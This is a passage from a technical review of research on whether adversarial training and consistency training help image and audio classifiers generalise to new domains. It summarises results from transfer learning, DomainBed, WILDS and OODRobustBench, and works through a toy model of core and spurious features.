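On the other four pairs, the model judged how similar two sentences were. The largest gain was between two sources of news text, where the correlation with the correct scores rose from 0.62 to 0.68. The only decline was between two kinds of caption, from 0.84 to 0.83. Most of the gains are small, and the published table does not include variation between runs. The four accuracy results are still notable because adversarial training barely changed accuracy on the original kind of text, so the gains did not have to offset a loss of clean accuracy, as they did for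 the image classifiers.

The best evidence for a gain in a real new domain comes from bird sounds. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on recordings people had made of individual birds, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, in which species sing over one another and over background noise. The networks received each recording as a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time, so the attacks could work much as they do on photographs. The score was mean average precision over species, which is 1 if the network ranks all recordings containing a given species above all those without it, for every species.

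Adversarial training raised the average score of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, from 0.38 to 0.41 across seven test sets. It raised the average score of AudioProtoPNet, which classifies sounds by comparing them with learned examples, from 0.38 to 0.42. The gains varied widely between test sets. AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on the noisy recordings from one site, but adversarial training made almost no difference on the set where both networks already scored 0.68. ConvNeXt got slightly worse on one set, falling from 0.24 to 0.23.

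Heinrich and colleagues used the same data augmentation for the ordinary networks, which makes the comparison fairer. But their method, based on TRADES, also perturbs the network's weights during training, and they did not test random noise of the same size. The worst-case changes to the input may therefore account for only part of the gain. They also chose the perturbation limit using outdoor recordings from an eighth site. The seven test sets stayed separate, but this choice used information about the new domain that Alhamoud and colleagues did not use.

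The gains tended to be larger where the training and test sounds differed more. The rank correlation between the gain and the size of this difference was 0.75 for attacks on the network's internal features and 0.43 for attacks on its answers. With only seven test sets, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, though the higher one comes close.

These networks were not robust in the usual sense. They were trained with one-step attacks at a limit of 0.1, but a ten-step attack on their answers at half that limit removed nearly all of their performance. The training attacks seem to have worked mainly as data augmentation, as in AdvProp, so the gain in accuracy is poor evidence that a classifier that withstands strong attacks would also do better in a new domain.

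### When the network can train on the new task

Adversarial training has a better record in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task continues training on another. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 new tasks, such as recognising aircraft models, bird species and kinds of food. In one test, they trained only a new final layer on the target images and kept the rest of the network fixed. In the other, called full fine-tuning, they updated all the weights. The table shows six of the tasks.

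| Target task | Fixed network: ordinary | Fixed network: robust | Full fine-tuning: ordinary | Full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

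When the network's weights were frozen, adversarially trained versions had higher average accuracy than ordinary ones on all 12 tasks, though on three of them the lead was less than a quarter of a percentage point. Full fine-tuning removed most of this advantage. The largest gain was then 3 points, on CIFAR-100, and the ordinary networks were ahead on two tasks, though those differences were statistically inconclusive.

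Adversarially trained networks transferred better even though they were less accurate on the original task. For one architecture, adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained with the same perturbation limit, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, so the best source network balances the two.

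That balance depends on the target task. The best ℓ2 limits were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while limits about ten times smaller tended to work better on the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution was part of the reason, because CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels and have little fine detail for a network to lose. When they shrank the images from every task to that size and enlarged them again, the best limits became much more similar. The large gains on CIFAR may therefore come more from the low resolution of its images than from any general advantage of robust features.

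Utrera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fine-tuning 14,400 networks on six target datasets. In their main comparison, robust source networks did better than ordinary ones on all six, especially when there were few target images, and they also learned faster. The lead was largest on house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the two datasets least like ImageNet. A network trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3 transferred better than networks trained with ℓ∞ limits. Utrera and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a robust network with a different limit transferred worse than an ordinary one.

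These results are compatible with the losses that Alhamoud and colleagues found, because labelled target images let the network change how it uses its features. Suppose one feature measures how furry an image looks and another measures the outline of the ears, and a classifier trained on photographs relies mostly on fur to recognise cats. It will miss most cats in line drawings, even if the ear feature works well there. With a few labelled drawings, training can shift the weight from fur to ears. Domain generalisation provides no such labels, so robust training could improve the ear feature and the classifier could still get the drawings wrong because it relies too little on that feature.

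Yi and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial pre-training raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 70.7%, a much smaller gain than from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself.

Fine-tuning can also change how well a network withstands attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) measured robustness repeatedly while a vision transformer was fine-tuned with seven methods, from updating only the final layer to updating every weight. On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy under a weak attack (1/255) rose to about 25% after about 400 updates and then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy rose to about 90%. The paper also tested networks fine-tuned on one domain of DomainNet, which has images in six styles,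 on the other domains. Accuracy in the unseen domains closely followed accuracy in the training domain and did not show the same decline.

This suggests that robustness to attacks and accuracy in new domains can change independently. The transformer had ordinary pre-training, so the result does not show what happens when the source network is robust. However, Utrera and colleagues cite evidence that robust networks lose more robustness when fine-tuning changes more of their layers.

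### Does resistance to attack survive a change of domain?

A robust classifier that is less accurate in a new domain may still withstand attacks there. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this by attacking images from the unseen domains with AutoAttack. The table gives their results for PGD training. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, give the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

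| Dataset | Accuracy under attack, training domains | Accuracy under attack, unseen domain | Share that stayed correct, training domains | Share that stayed correct, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 82% | 75% |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 73% | 65% |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 74% | 68% |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 74% | 14% |
| CAMELYON17 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 87% | 67% |

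On the first three datasets, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell by only 6 to 8 points, so most of the drop in accuracy under attack came from images that the network already got wrong without an attack. On TerraIncognita, robustness also fell sharply, and six out of seven correctly classified images changed label under attack. Ordinary networks had almost no accuracy under attack in any domain.

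Certified robustness also carried over. With randomised smoothing, the average certified radius on PACS was only about 6% smaller in the unseen domain, although the drop was about four times as large in the new hospital. Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness carried over. Photographs were the PACS domain least like the others by one common measure, yet they had the best certified robustness to resizing and shifting.

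Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested many more classifiers, running 60,700 evaluations on 706 robust networks, each trained on a single source of images. The 23 changes of data were the 15 common corruptions and eight natural test sets, such as ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. They tested each network on the changed data using the kind of attack it had trained against. They also tested the networks on the original images with six unfamiliar attacks, some of which shifted colours or bent the image slightly. The table shows the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points.

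| Training data and attack | Changed data | Unfamiliar attacks | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 31 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 24 |

The overall drops of 18, 31 and 24 points therefore combine two problems. For ℓ2 networks, most of the loss came from unfamiliar attacks. According to the OODRobustBench website, these networks were trained with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, then tested on attacks that included an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. That limit allows much larger changes, measured by ℓ2 distance, than the networks saw in training, so a large drop is unsurprising.

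Networks that were more robust on familiar data were usually more robust on changed data as well. For ℓ∞ networks on CIFAR-10, a straight line predicts accuracy under attack on the natural test sets almost perfectly (R² = 0.99):

robust accuracy on new data = 0.64 × robust accuracy on familiar data − 6.3

The formula gives 25.7% for a network that scores 50% on familiar data and 38.5% for one that scores 70%, so a 20-point improvement on familiar data corresponds to about 13 points on the new data. If the linear relationship held up to 100%, a network that withstood every attack on familiar images would score only 58% on the natural test sets. For ImageNet, the predicted ceiling across all changes of data was 43%. The conference version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), concludes that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under such changes.

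Some networks were exceptions to this trend. One lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images also contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. Another ranked 70th on familiar attacks and data but third overall, because it did unusually well against unfamiliar attacks. The trend was also weaker for several kinds of image changes, including fog and contrast.

As in the tests by Kireev and colleagues, the network most robust to attacks was not the most accurate on unattacked images. On changed CIFAR-10 data, the network with the highest accuracy under attack on familiar data classified 76.0% of unattacked images correctly. A network designed to handle common corruptions classified 83.5% correctly, although it scored only 1.0% under attack even on familiar images. Both averages on changed data include common corruptions, which favours the second network.

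The last table brings the main comparisons together. Unless it gives another unit, differences are in percentage points.

| Study | Shift | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | Attack robustness and effective robustness | Correlation of −0.05 |
| Taori and colleagues | Neighbouring video frames, two datasets | Adversarial and ordinary ResNet-50 | Accuracy 8.5 and 0.7 lower |
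| Taori and colleagues | Photographs to renditions (ImageNet-R) | One PGD-trained network and its ordinary version | Accuracy 5.7 higher |
| Alhamoud and colleagues | Unseen domain, five datasets | PGD and ordinary training | Accuracy 2.2 to 16.6 lower |
| Yi and colleagues | New kinds of text, eight pairs | ℓ∞ adversarial and ordinary training of BERT | Better on seven pairs, mostly by 1 to 2 |
| Heinrich and colleagues | Individual birds to outdoor recordings | TRADES-based and ordinary training | Mean precision up from 0.38 to 0.41 and 0.42 |
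| Salman and colleagues | 12 new tasks, with target labels | Robust and ordinary pre-training | Up to 21 higher with a fixed network, up to 3 with full fine-tuning |
| Utrera and colleagues | Six new tasks, with target labels | Robust and ordinary pre-training | Higher on all six, most with few images |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | One DomainNet style to the others | Accuracy at successive stages of fine-tuning | Followed accuracy in the training domain |
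| *OODRobustBench* | 23 changes of data, six unfamiliar attacks | Robust accuracy before and after the change | 18, 31 and 24 lower in three settings |

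## Does consistency training improve accuracy in new domains?

Consistency training has a better record in new domains than adversarial training on pixels, particularly when the new domain differs in style, such as sketches instead of photographs. Much of the gain comes from training on altered images, though. In one direct test, a network trained on the same altered images with ordinary labels did nearly as well. The consistency loss can help much more when training includes unlabelled images from the new domain, but even then it often fails on satellite, wildlife and medical images.

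### Training with and without images from the new domain

In domain generalisation, a model is trained without any images from the target domain, which is the domain it is tested on. In unsupervised domain adaptation, it is also trained on unlabelled target images. Adaptation is often realistic: a hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier has its own slides, though it may not have labels for them.

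The difference between domain generalisation and adaptation matters for consistency training because the consistency loss needs no labels. Suppose a network learns from labelled photographs and will have to classify sketches. In domain generalisation, the loss can only compare photographs with changed versions of themselves, but in adaptation it can do the same with unlabelled sketches. If strong changes, such as removing colour, make some photographs and sketches look alike, labels can spread from the photographs to the sketches, as they do between connected images in semi-supervised learning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, give much the same explanation of why the loss helps with adaptation.

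### Choosing a network without seeing the test domain

Testing domain generalisation on PACS takes four rounds of training, each leaving out a different domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports that plain training reached 88.1% accuracy on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches, an average of 85.7%.

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weight on a consistency loss. Researchers normally choose them by accuracy on held-out images that resemble the test images, but domain generalisation is supposed to do without such images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that some earlier papers did not describe how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test domain. DomainBed, the collection of tests they built, compares three ways of choosing:

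- Hold back some images from every training domain and keep the network that is most accurate on them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, find the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrain on all of them.
- Use labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an "oracle" and do not accept it as a valid benchmark.

How settings are chosen can matter more than the training method. On TerraIncognita, the wildlife photograph dataset, plain training scored 47.2% with settings chosen on the training domains and 52.7% with settings chosen on the test domain. When settings were chosen on the training domains, no other method in the comparison beat plain training there by more than 2.1 points. A paper that tuned its method on the test domain, but not its baseline, could therefore report a large gain even if the method had no effect.

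Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight methods designed for new domains. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each test domain, and ran the whole study three times. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy over seven datasets, and the best alternative averaged 67.2%. Their plain networks also beat the best published results on PACS and three other datasets, probably because they were larger, better tuned and trained with stronger augmentation than earlier baselines. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) lists later results on five datasets, where plain training averaged 63.3%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of a network's internal features similar across domains, averaged 64.5%.

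None of the eight methods in DomainBed's first release compares an image with a changed copy, so these results do not test consistency training itself. They still set a standard for such a test, in which the plain baseline gets the same network, augmentation and tuning as the new method, and a one-point gain counts as small.

### Random and adversarial transformations under one loss

Xiao and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes using the same consistency loss. As in UDA, the loss is the KL divergence between the outputs for the original and changed images, with the original's output held fixed. The random changes come from a set like RandAugment's, which includes rotations, shifts and shears as well as changes to colour, brightness or contrast.

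For the adversarial changes, a second network takes each image and outputs six numbers that determine how to shift, rotate, stretch and shear it. The transformed image's pixels have a usable gradient with respect to these numbers, so the second network can learn to increase the divergence while the classifier learns to reduce it. Most of the colour operations have no such gradient, so the search covers only geometric changes.

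The table shows accuracy on each PACS domain after training on only the other three. The network is AlexNet, an early image classifier, and each figure is an average of three runs. The 2023 journal version gives the same figures.

| Training | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.3% | 74.5% | 63.7% | 90.8% | 74.3% |
| Consistency, random colour | 71.4% | 72.4% | 71.4% | 90.2% | 76.4% |
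| Consistency, random geometry | 71.1% | 72.4% | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.5% |
| Consistency, adversarial geometry | 70.9% | 73.5% | 69.7% | 90.8% | 76.2% |
| Consistency, random colour and geometry | 73.1% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 91.6% | 76.5% |
| Consistency, random colour and adversarial geometry | 74.0% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 91.2% | 77.4% |

Adversarial geometric changes did slightly better than random ones, both alone and combined with random colour changes. The advantage was at most 1 point, and the tables do not include the variation between runs. Random colour changes alone did about as well as adversarial geometric changes alone, so the kind of change mattered at least as much as whether the method searched for the worst case.

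Most of the improvement over plain training was on sketches and paintings. Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, and every version lowered accuracy on cartoons. On VLCS, where all four domains are photographs, the full method raised average accuracy only from 74.9% to 75.5%. On OfficeHome, with a ResNet-18, it raised the average from 63.0% to 65.3%, and the largest gain was on clip art, from 49.1% to 54.7%. The method therefore helped most when the style of the images changed.

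Xiao and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new set of 2,000 images collected in the same way as the original. All the methods made more errors there than on the original test images, and none had a significant advantage. The same training reduced errors on artificially corrupted images, so a method can protect against blur and noise without helping on new photographs of the same kind as the originals.

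The comparison does not fully meet DomainBed's standard. Xiao and colleagues chose the number and strength of the random operations by experimenting on PACS and one other dataset, so some of the gain on PACS may come from tuning. Network size also matters more than any difference in the table. With a ResNet-18, their full method averaged 82.7% on PACS, 3 points below the plain ResNet-50 from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

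### How much comes from the consistency loss?

Xiao and colleagues reran their full method with the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead of the consistency loss, so the network learned the true label of each changed image. This separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the transformations.

| Training | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Plain, with the same type of augmentation | 75.5% | 79.4% |
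| Full method, cross-entropy on changed images | 77.1% | 82.2% |
| Full method, consistency loss | 77.4% | 82.7% |

The consistency loss added 0.3 points for AlexNet and 0.5 for ResNet-18, out of total gains of 3.1 and 4.1 points. On sketches, AlexNet did better without it, at 73.9% compared with 72.4%. Xiao and colleagues call the two versions similar and say they kept the consistency loss so that one method could cover both generalisation and adaptation.

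This small difference makes sense when every training image has a label, because the label already pushes the outputs for an image and its changed copy towards the same answer. A consistency loss can still make training easier when the changes are very strong, as in the stability training experiments with noise, but it adds no information about the new domain.

In adaptation, the target images have no labels, so training on them can't use cross-entropy with the true label. When Xiao and colleagues added unlabelled images from the target domain, the ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS rose from 82.7% to 92.3%. Its accuracy on sketches was 69.1% with plain training, 77.0% with the full method, and 87.1% when they also added unlabelled sketches. The adversarial search no longer improved the average, which was also 92.3% with random colour changes alone.

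Not all of that gain comes from the consistency loss, because training for adaptation also included a term that rewards confident answers on target images. MDD, a rival method that reduces a measure of the difference between domains and has no consistency loss, reached 90.9% with unlabelled target images. For a cleaner estimate, Xiao and colleagues added a consistency loss to an earlier method that trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.7% on PACS, from 65.3% to 66.7% on OfficeHome and from 84.2% to 87.7% on ImageCLEF-DA, a set of photographs from three sources. In these tests the loss improved accuracy modestly, and access to the target images helped more.

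### Letting a network invent the changes

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* that fixed augmentations protect only against small shifts, such as noise and other corruptions. Someone who knows that the test images will be rotated can train on rotations, but in domain generalisation nobody knows in advance how the test images will differ. A fixed set of shears, rotations and colour shifts may also include nothing like the change from a photograph to a line drawing. Adversarial changes to individual pixels have a similar limitation, because they stay close to the original image.

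Their method, ALT (adversarially learned transformations), uses a small neural network to produce the changes. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Give a five-layer network new random weights. It takes in an image and produces another image of the same size.
2. Update those weights for ten steps to raise the classifier's loss. A penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels discourages the network from simply adding noise or erasing the object.
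3. Optionally, make another copy of each image with a fixed augmentation method, either AugMix or RandConv, which passes the image through a random filter.
4. Update the classifier with an ordinary loss and a consistency loss. The consistency loss compares the outputs for the original and both copies with their average.

Any pixel can change by any amount, and the number of steps controls how strong the overall change is. With zero steps, the network would act much like RandConv. The network's weights start afresh for each batch, so the classifier keeps training on new kinds of change.

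Gokhale and colleagues trained on a single domain and tested on each of the others, which is harder than training on three. The table gives the average accuracy over all pairs of domains for PACS and OfficeHome. For digits, it gives the average accuracy on four other digit datasets after training on a small part of MNIST.

| Training | PACS | OfficeHome | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54.3% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
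| Adversarial changes to pixels | 58.7% | not tested | 54.6% |
| AugMix | 59.6% | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| RandConv | 60.3% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| RandConv and AugMix | 61.7% | 53.9% | not tested |
| ALT, adversary network only | 63.6% | 58.8% | 72.5% |
| ALT with RandConv | 64.2% | 59.4% | 73.9% |
| ALT with AugMix | 64.7% | 59.5% | 74.4% |

ALT improved on plain training by a clear margin on PACS and digits and by about 3 points on OfficeHome. The fixed methods, RandConv and AugMix, were less reliable. RandConv raised accuracy on digits by 19 points but lowered it on OfficeHome, while AugMix raised it on OfficeHome but barely on digits. On PACS, combining RandConv and AugMix raised accuracy less than the adversary network did alone, so ALT's advantage does not come just from having more kinds of change.

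A fixed augmentation can help greatly with even a large shift if it happens to suit that shift, but it can lower accuracy on others. Going from photographs to sketches is one of the largest shifts in PACS, and RandConv raised accuracy there from 29.1% to 50.5%, close to the 50.8% that the adversary network alone scored. RandConv lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% when the network trained on paintings and classified photographs. The learned changes were a safer choice when the target was unknown, although on OfficeHome they beat AugMix by only 0.3 points without a fixed augmentation and 1 point when combined with one.

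AugMix and RandConv also use consistency losses, so the table mainly compares kinds of input change. In a separate experiment on digits, Gokhale and colleagues varied the weight on the consistency loss. More weight improved accuracy up to a point, but accuracy fell to chance when all the weight was on the consistency loss, which ignores the labels. Raising this weight always lowered the weight on the classification loss, so the experiment cannot show how much the consistency loss contributes on its own.

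### Unlabelled data from hospitals, satellites and cameras

The gains on PACS and OfficeHome come mostly from changes in artistic style. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested whether unlabelled data also helps with shifts that occur in practice. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets from WILDS, the collection that includes the tumour images in CAMELYON17. Where possible, the unlabelled examples came from the target domain. They chose the settings using labelled data from a domain that was in neither the training data nor the test data.

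Their comparison nearly separates the ingredients of FixMatch. They trained one set of plain networks without augmentation and another with it. Pseudo-Label uses pseudo-labels as FixMatch does, but doesn't enforce consistency between weak and strong changes. Noisy Student also uses weak and strong changes, but it first trains a "teacher" network fully on the labelled images, then uses the teacher's answers to train a new network.

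The next table gives results in the new domain. The wildlife score, macro F1, accounts for both missed and false detections and counts every species equally. The wealth score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. Sagawa and colleagues added the last row, which is not from WILDS, to check that their versions of the methods worked on a standard test.

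| Task | Plain, no augmentation | Plain, augmentation | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.8% | 82.0% | 67.7% | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 33.7% | 34.8% | 33.7% | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Wildlife, new cameras (macro F1) | 30.6 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries (correlation) | 0.50 | 0.49 | not tested | 0.30 | 0.42 |
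| Photographs to sketches (DomainNet) | 34.9% | 35.9% | 36.1% | 50.2% | 39.7% |

On DomainNet, augmentation raised accuracy by 1 point and FixMatch added 14 more. Pseudo-labels alone did no better than plain training with augmentation, so nearly all of FixMatch's gain seems to come from consistent predictions on weakly and strongly changed versions of the same sketch. This is the best evidence in these studies that a consistency loss can greatly improve accuracy in a new domain.

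On the four WILDS tasks, FixMatch did worse than plain training with augmentation. It lost the most accuracy on tumours, where augmentation alone had raised accuracy by 11 points. One of the augmentations shifts colours at random, which imitates the different stains that hospitals use on their slides. The tumour results are noisy, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs for augmentation alone. The tumour accuracies are also lower than the 93.6% that Alhamoud and colleagues got with ordinary training, probably in part because Sagawa and colleagues did not start from ImageNet weights on this dataset.

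Noisy Student beat plain training on tumours and land use, and its tumour results varied much less between runs. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch's labels may be the problem, because it assigns new ones in every batch from the start of training, while the network is still inaccurate. This would worsen confirmation bias. But poor early labels cannot be the whole explanation, because FixMatch greatly improved accuracy on DomainNet, where the plain network got only about a third of sketches right.

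Another difference is that Sagawa and colleagues used labelled sketches to choose the settings for DomainNet. This is common practice, but they note that it overestimates how well a method would do in real adaptation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warned about this kind of oracle. Using the labels could explain some of the difference between DomainNet and WILDS, but it is unlikely to explain a 14-point gain because plain training had the same advantage.

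For wildlife, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than those in the test, and no method improved on plain training. The images did contain useful information, since the network's score rose from 32.2 to 44.0 when Sagawa and colleagues gave it the true labels for most of them. For land use, true labels for the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 34.8% to 58.7%, while Noisy Student gained only 3 points from the same images without labels.

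SwAV, which learns from unlabelled images before any training on labels, had the best result on tumours, at 91.4%. It sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put changed copies of an image in the same cluster, which is a kind of consistency training on internal features. It also beat plain training on land use but did worse on wildlife and wealth.

The remaining four datasets show how much these methods depend on suitable input changes. Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on text, molecules, or photographs of wheat fields, where the task is to draw a box around each head of wheat. Cropping a photograph can cut off some of the wheat, which changes the correct boxes, so a consistency loss would teach the wrong answer. No method clearly beat plain training on any of the four.

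Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, has a similar constraint. A change of colour or style leaves each object in place, so a consistency loss can compare the outputs for the original and changed images pixel by pixel. But a rotation moves the objects, so training has to rotate one output to match the other before comparing them.

### Different shifts favour different methods

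Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 networks to compare 19 methods under three kinds of shift. Their running example is a network that has to recognise shapes of different colours, with all combinations of shape and colour equally common in the test:

- With a spurious correlation, most of the ellipses in training are blue and most of the hearts are red, so the network can learn colour instead of shape.
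- In low-data drift, training includes only a handful of red shapes.
- In unseen data shift, training includes no red shapes at all.

Under spurious correlation, CycleGAN performed most consistently. It learns to change one property of an image while keeping the rest, so it could turn a red heart blue so that colour no longer predicts shape. Under low-data drift, pre-training on ImageNet performed most consistently. Standard augmentation helped with both. Unlike Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Wiles and colleagues conclude that the field has made progress over plain training, and that augmentation and pre-training bring large gains in many cases. But no method was best across all datasets and shifts, and they found no easy way to choose one in advance.

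Their study includes AugMix but leaves out its consistency loss, so it supports the use of augmentation without showing that outputs should also agree.

The value of pre-training also makes it uncertain whether the older gains of a few points for AlexNet or a ResNet-18 would carry over to a network like CLIP or DINOv2. In few-label tests by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, FixMatch did not help such networks on average, which suggests that the gains may not carry over, although those tests did not include new domains.

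## Why can smoothing help in one domain and harm in another?

To resist a set of input changes, a classifier has to rely on features that those changes cannot reverse, which may not predict the label in a new domain. Core features, such as the shape of a bird's bill, predict the label everywhere, while spurious features, such as the lake behind the bird, predict it only in the training domains. If the allowed changes mostly damage spurious features, smoothing pushes the classifier towards core ones and should help in a new domain. Smoothing should do harm there if the changes mostly damage core features, because it then pushes the classifier towards spurious ones.

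### A core feature that is too small

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, equally often, and each input has two features. The core feature is always 0.5 times the label. The spurious feature is 2 times the label in 90% of training cases and −2 times the label in the rest. A "core rule" that predicts the label from the sign of the core feature is right on all the training data, and a "spurious rule" that uses the sign of the spurious feature is right on 90%.

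If an attacker can move each feature by up to 1.2, the core rule fails on every input, because 0.5 can become −0.7. The spurious feature can only fall from 2 to 0.8, so the spurious rule still gets 90% of inputs right.

No rule can do better. The inputs (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2) have different labels, but the attacker can turn either into (0, 2), so a rule can withstand the attack on only one of them. The first is nine times as common, so the best rule gets that one right under every allowed change. It must therefore answer +1 everywhere within 1.2 of (0.5, 2), including at (−0.5, 2). The same argument applies to the inputs with −2, so the best robust rule gives the spurious feature's answer on every unattacked input.

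In a new domain where the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the spurious rule scores 10% and the core rule scores 100%. The limit determines which rule adversarial training favours. With a limit of 0.4, the core feature never falls below 0.1 in the label's direction, so the core rule withstands every attack. With any limit between 0.5 and 2, adversarial training favours the spurious rule.

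The spurious rule can also do better in a new domain. Suppose a new camera adds 1 to both features, and the spurious feature still agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature is now 1.5 or 0.5, so the core rule always answers +1 and scores 50%. The spurious feature is now 3 or −1, so it keeps its sign and the spurious rule still scores 90%.

Random noise can lead to the same choice as the attack. Suppose training adds uniform noise between −1.2 and 1.2 to each feature and keeps the true label. A noisy copy that lands on (−0.5, 2) could have come from (0.5, 2) or (−0.5, 2). Each original spreads its copies evenly over a square of the same size, so the odds are nine to one that the copy's label is +1. The most accurate rule for noisy data therefore predicts +1 there, although the clean input at that point has the label −1. This rule's predictions match the spurious feature at all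 four clean points, and its accuracy on clean inputs in the new domain is 10%.

A consistency loss that ignores the labels has a similar effect. This noise flips 29% of the core rule's answers and none of the spurious rule's. If the loss is the error rate on clean inputs plus λ times the share of flipped answers, the spurious rule has a lower loss than the core rule when λ is above about 0.34.

Other random changes would favour the core rule. If training replaced the spurious feature with +2 or −2 at random and left the core feature alone, the spurious rule would be right on only half of the changed copies and the core rule on all. In this example, which feature the changes damage matters more than whether training picks them by search or at random.

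### Norms and feature sizes

In 2022, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this problem for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They assumed that the true number depends only on core features, and that the spurious features are correlated with those. For squared error, an attack with limit ε changes the loss on each example to

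(|error| + ε × ‖w‖)²

where ‖w‖ is a measure of the size of the weights that depends on the attack. It is the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack, their ordinary length for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. Adversarial training therefore accepts somewhat larger errors in return for smaller weights by that measure.

When a core and a spurious feature are almost identical in the training data, the weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, predict about as well as (0.5, 0.5). Splitting the weight reduces ‖w‖ from 1 to 0.5 against an ℓ1 attacker and to 0.71 against an ℓ2 attacker, because these attackers have a limit on the combined change to both features. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, ‖w‖ stays at 1 because the limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker can change both by the full amount.

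The ℓ∞ result depends on the scale of the features. If the spurious feature is four times as large as the core one, as in the two-feature example, a weight of 0.25 on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature. ‖w‖ is then 0.25 for all three attacks, so ℓ∞ training favours the spurious feature as well.

Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in calculations with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training put a larger share of the squared weights on the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only when the researchers increased the scale of the spurious features. When they then broke the correlation between core and spurious features, the models that used both lost more accuracy than models that used only core features.

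### Do adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds?

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on images by comparing ordinary ImageNet networks with 20 adversarially trained ones. The 20 were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s trained with ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five limits on perturbation size for each attack type.

The most direct test used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. One version places each object on a background from another image of its own class. The other uses a background from a random class. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger drop than the ordinary networks. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

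Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the kind of bird. They trained only a new final layer on each network, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary network.

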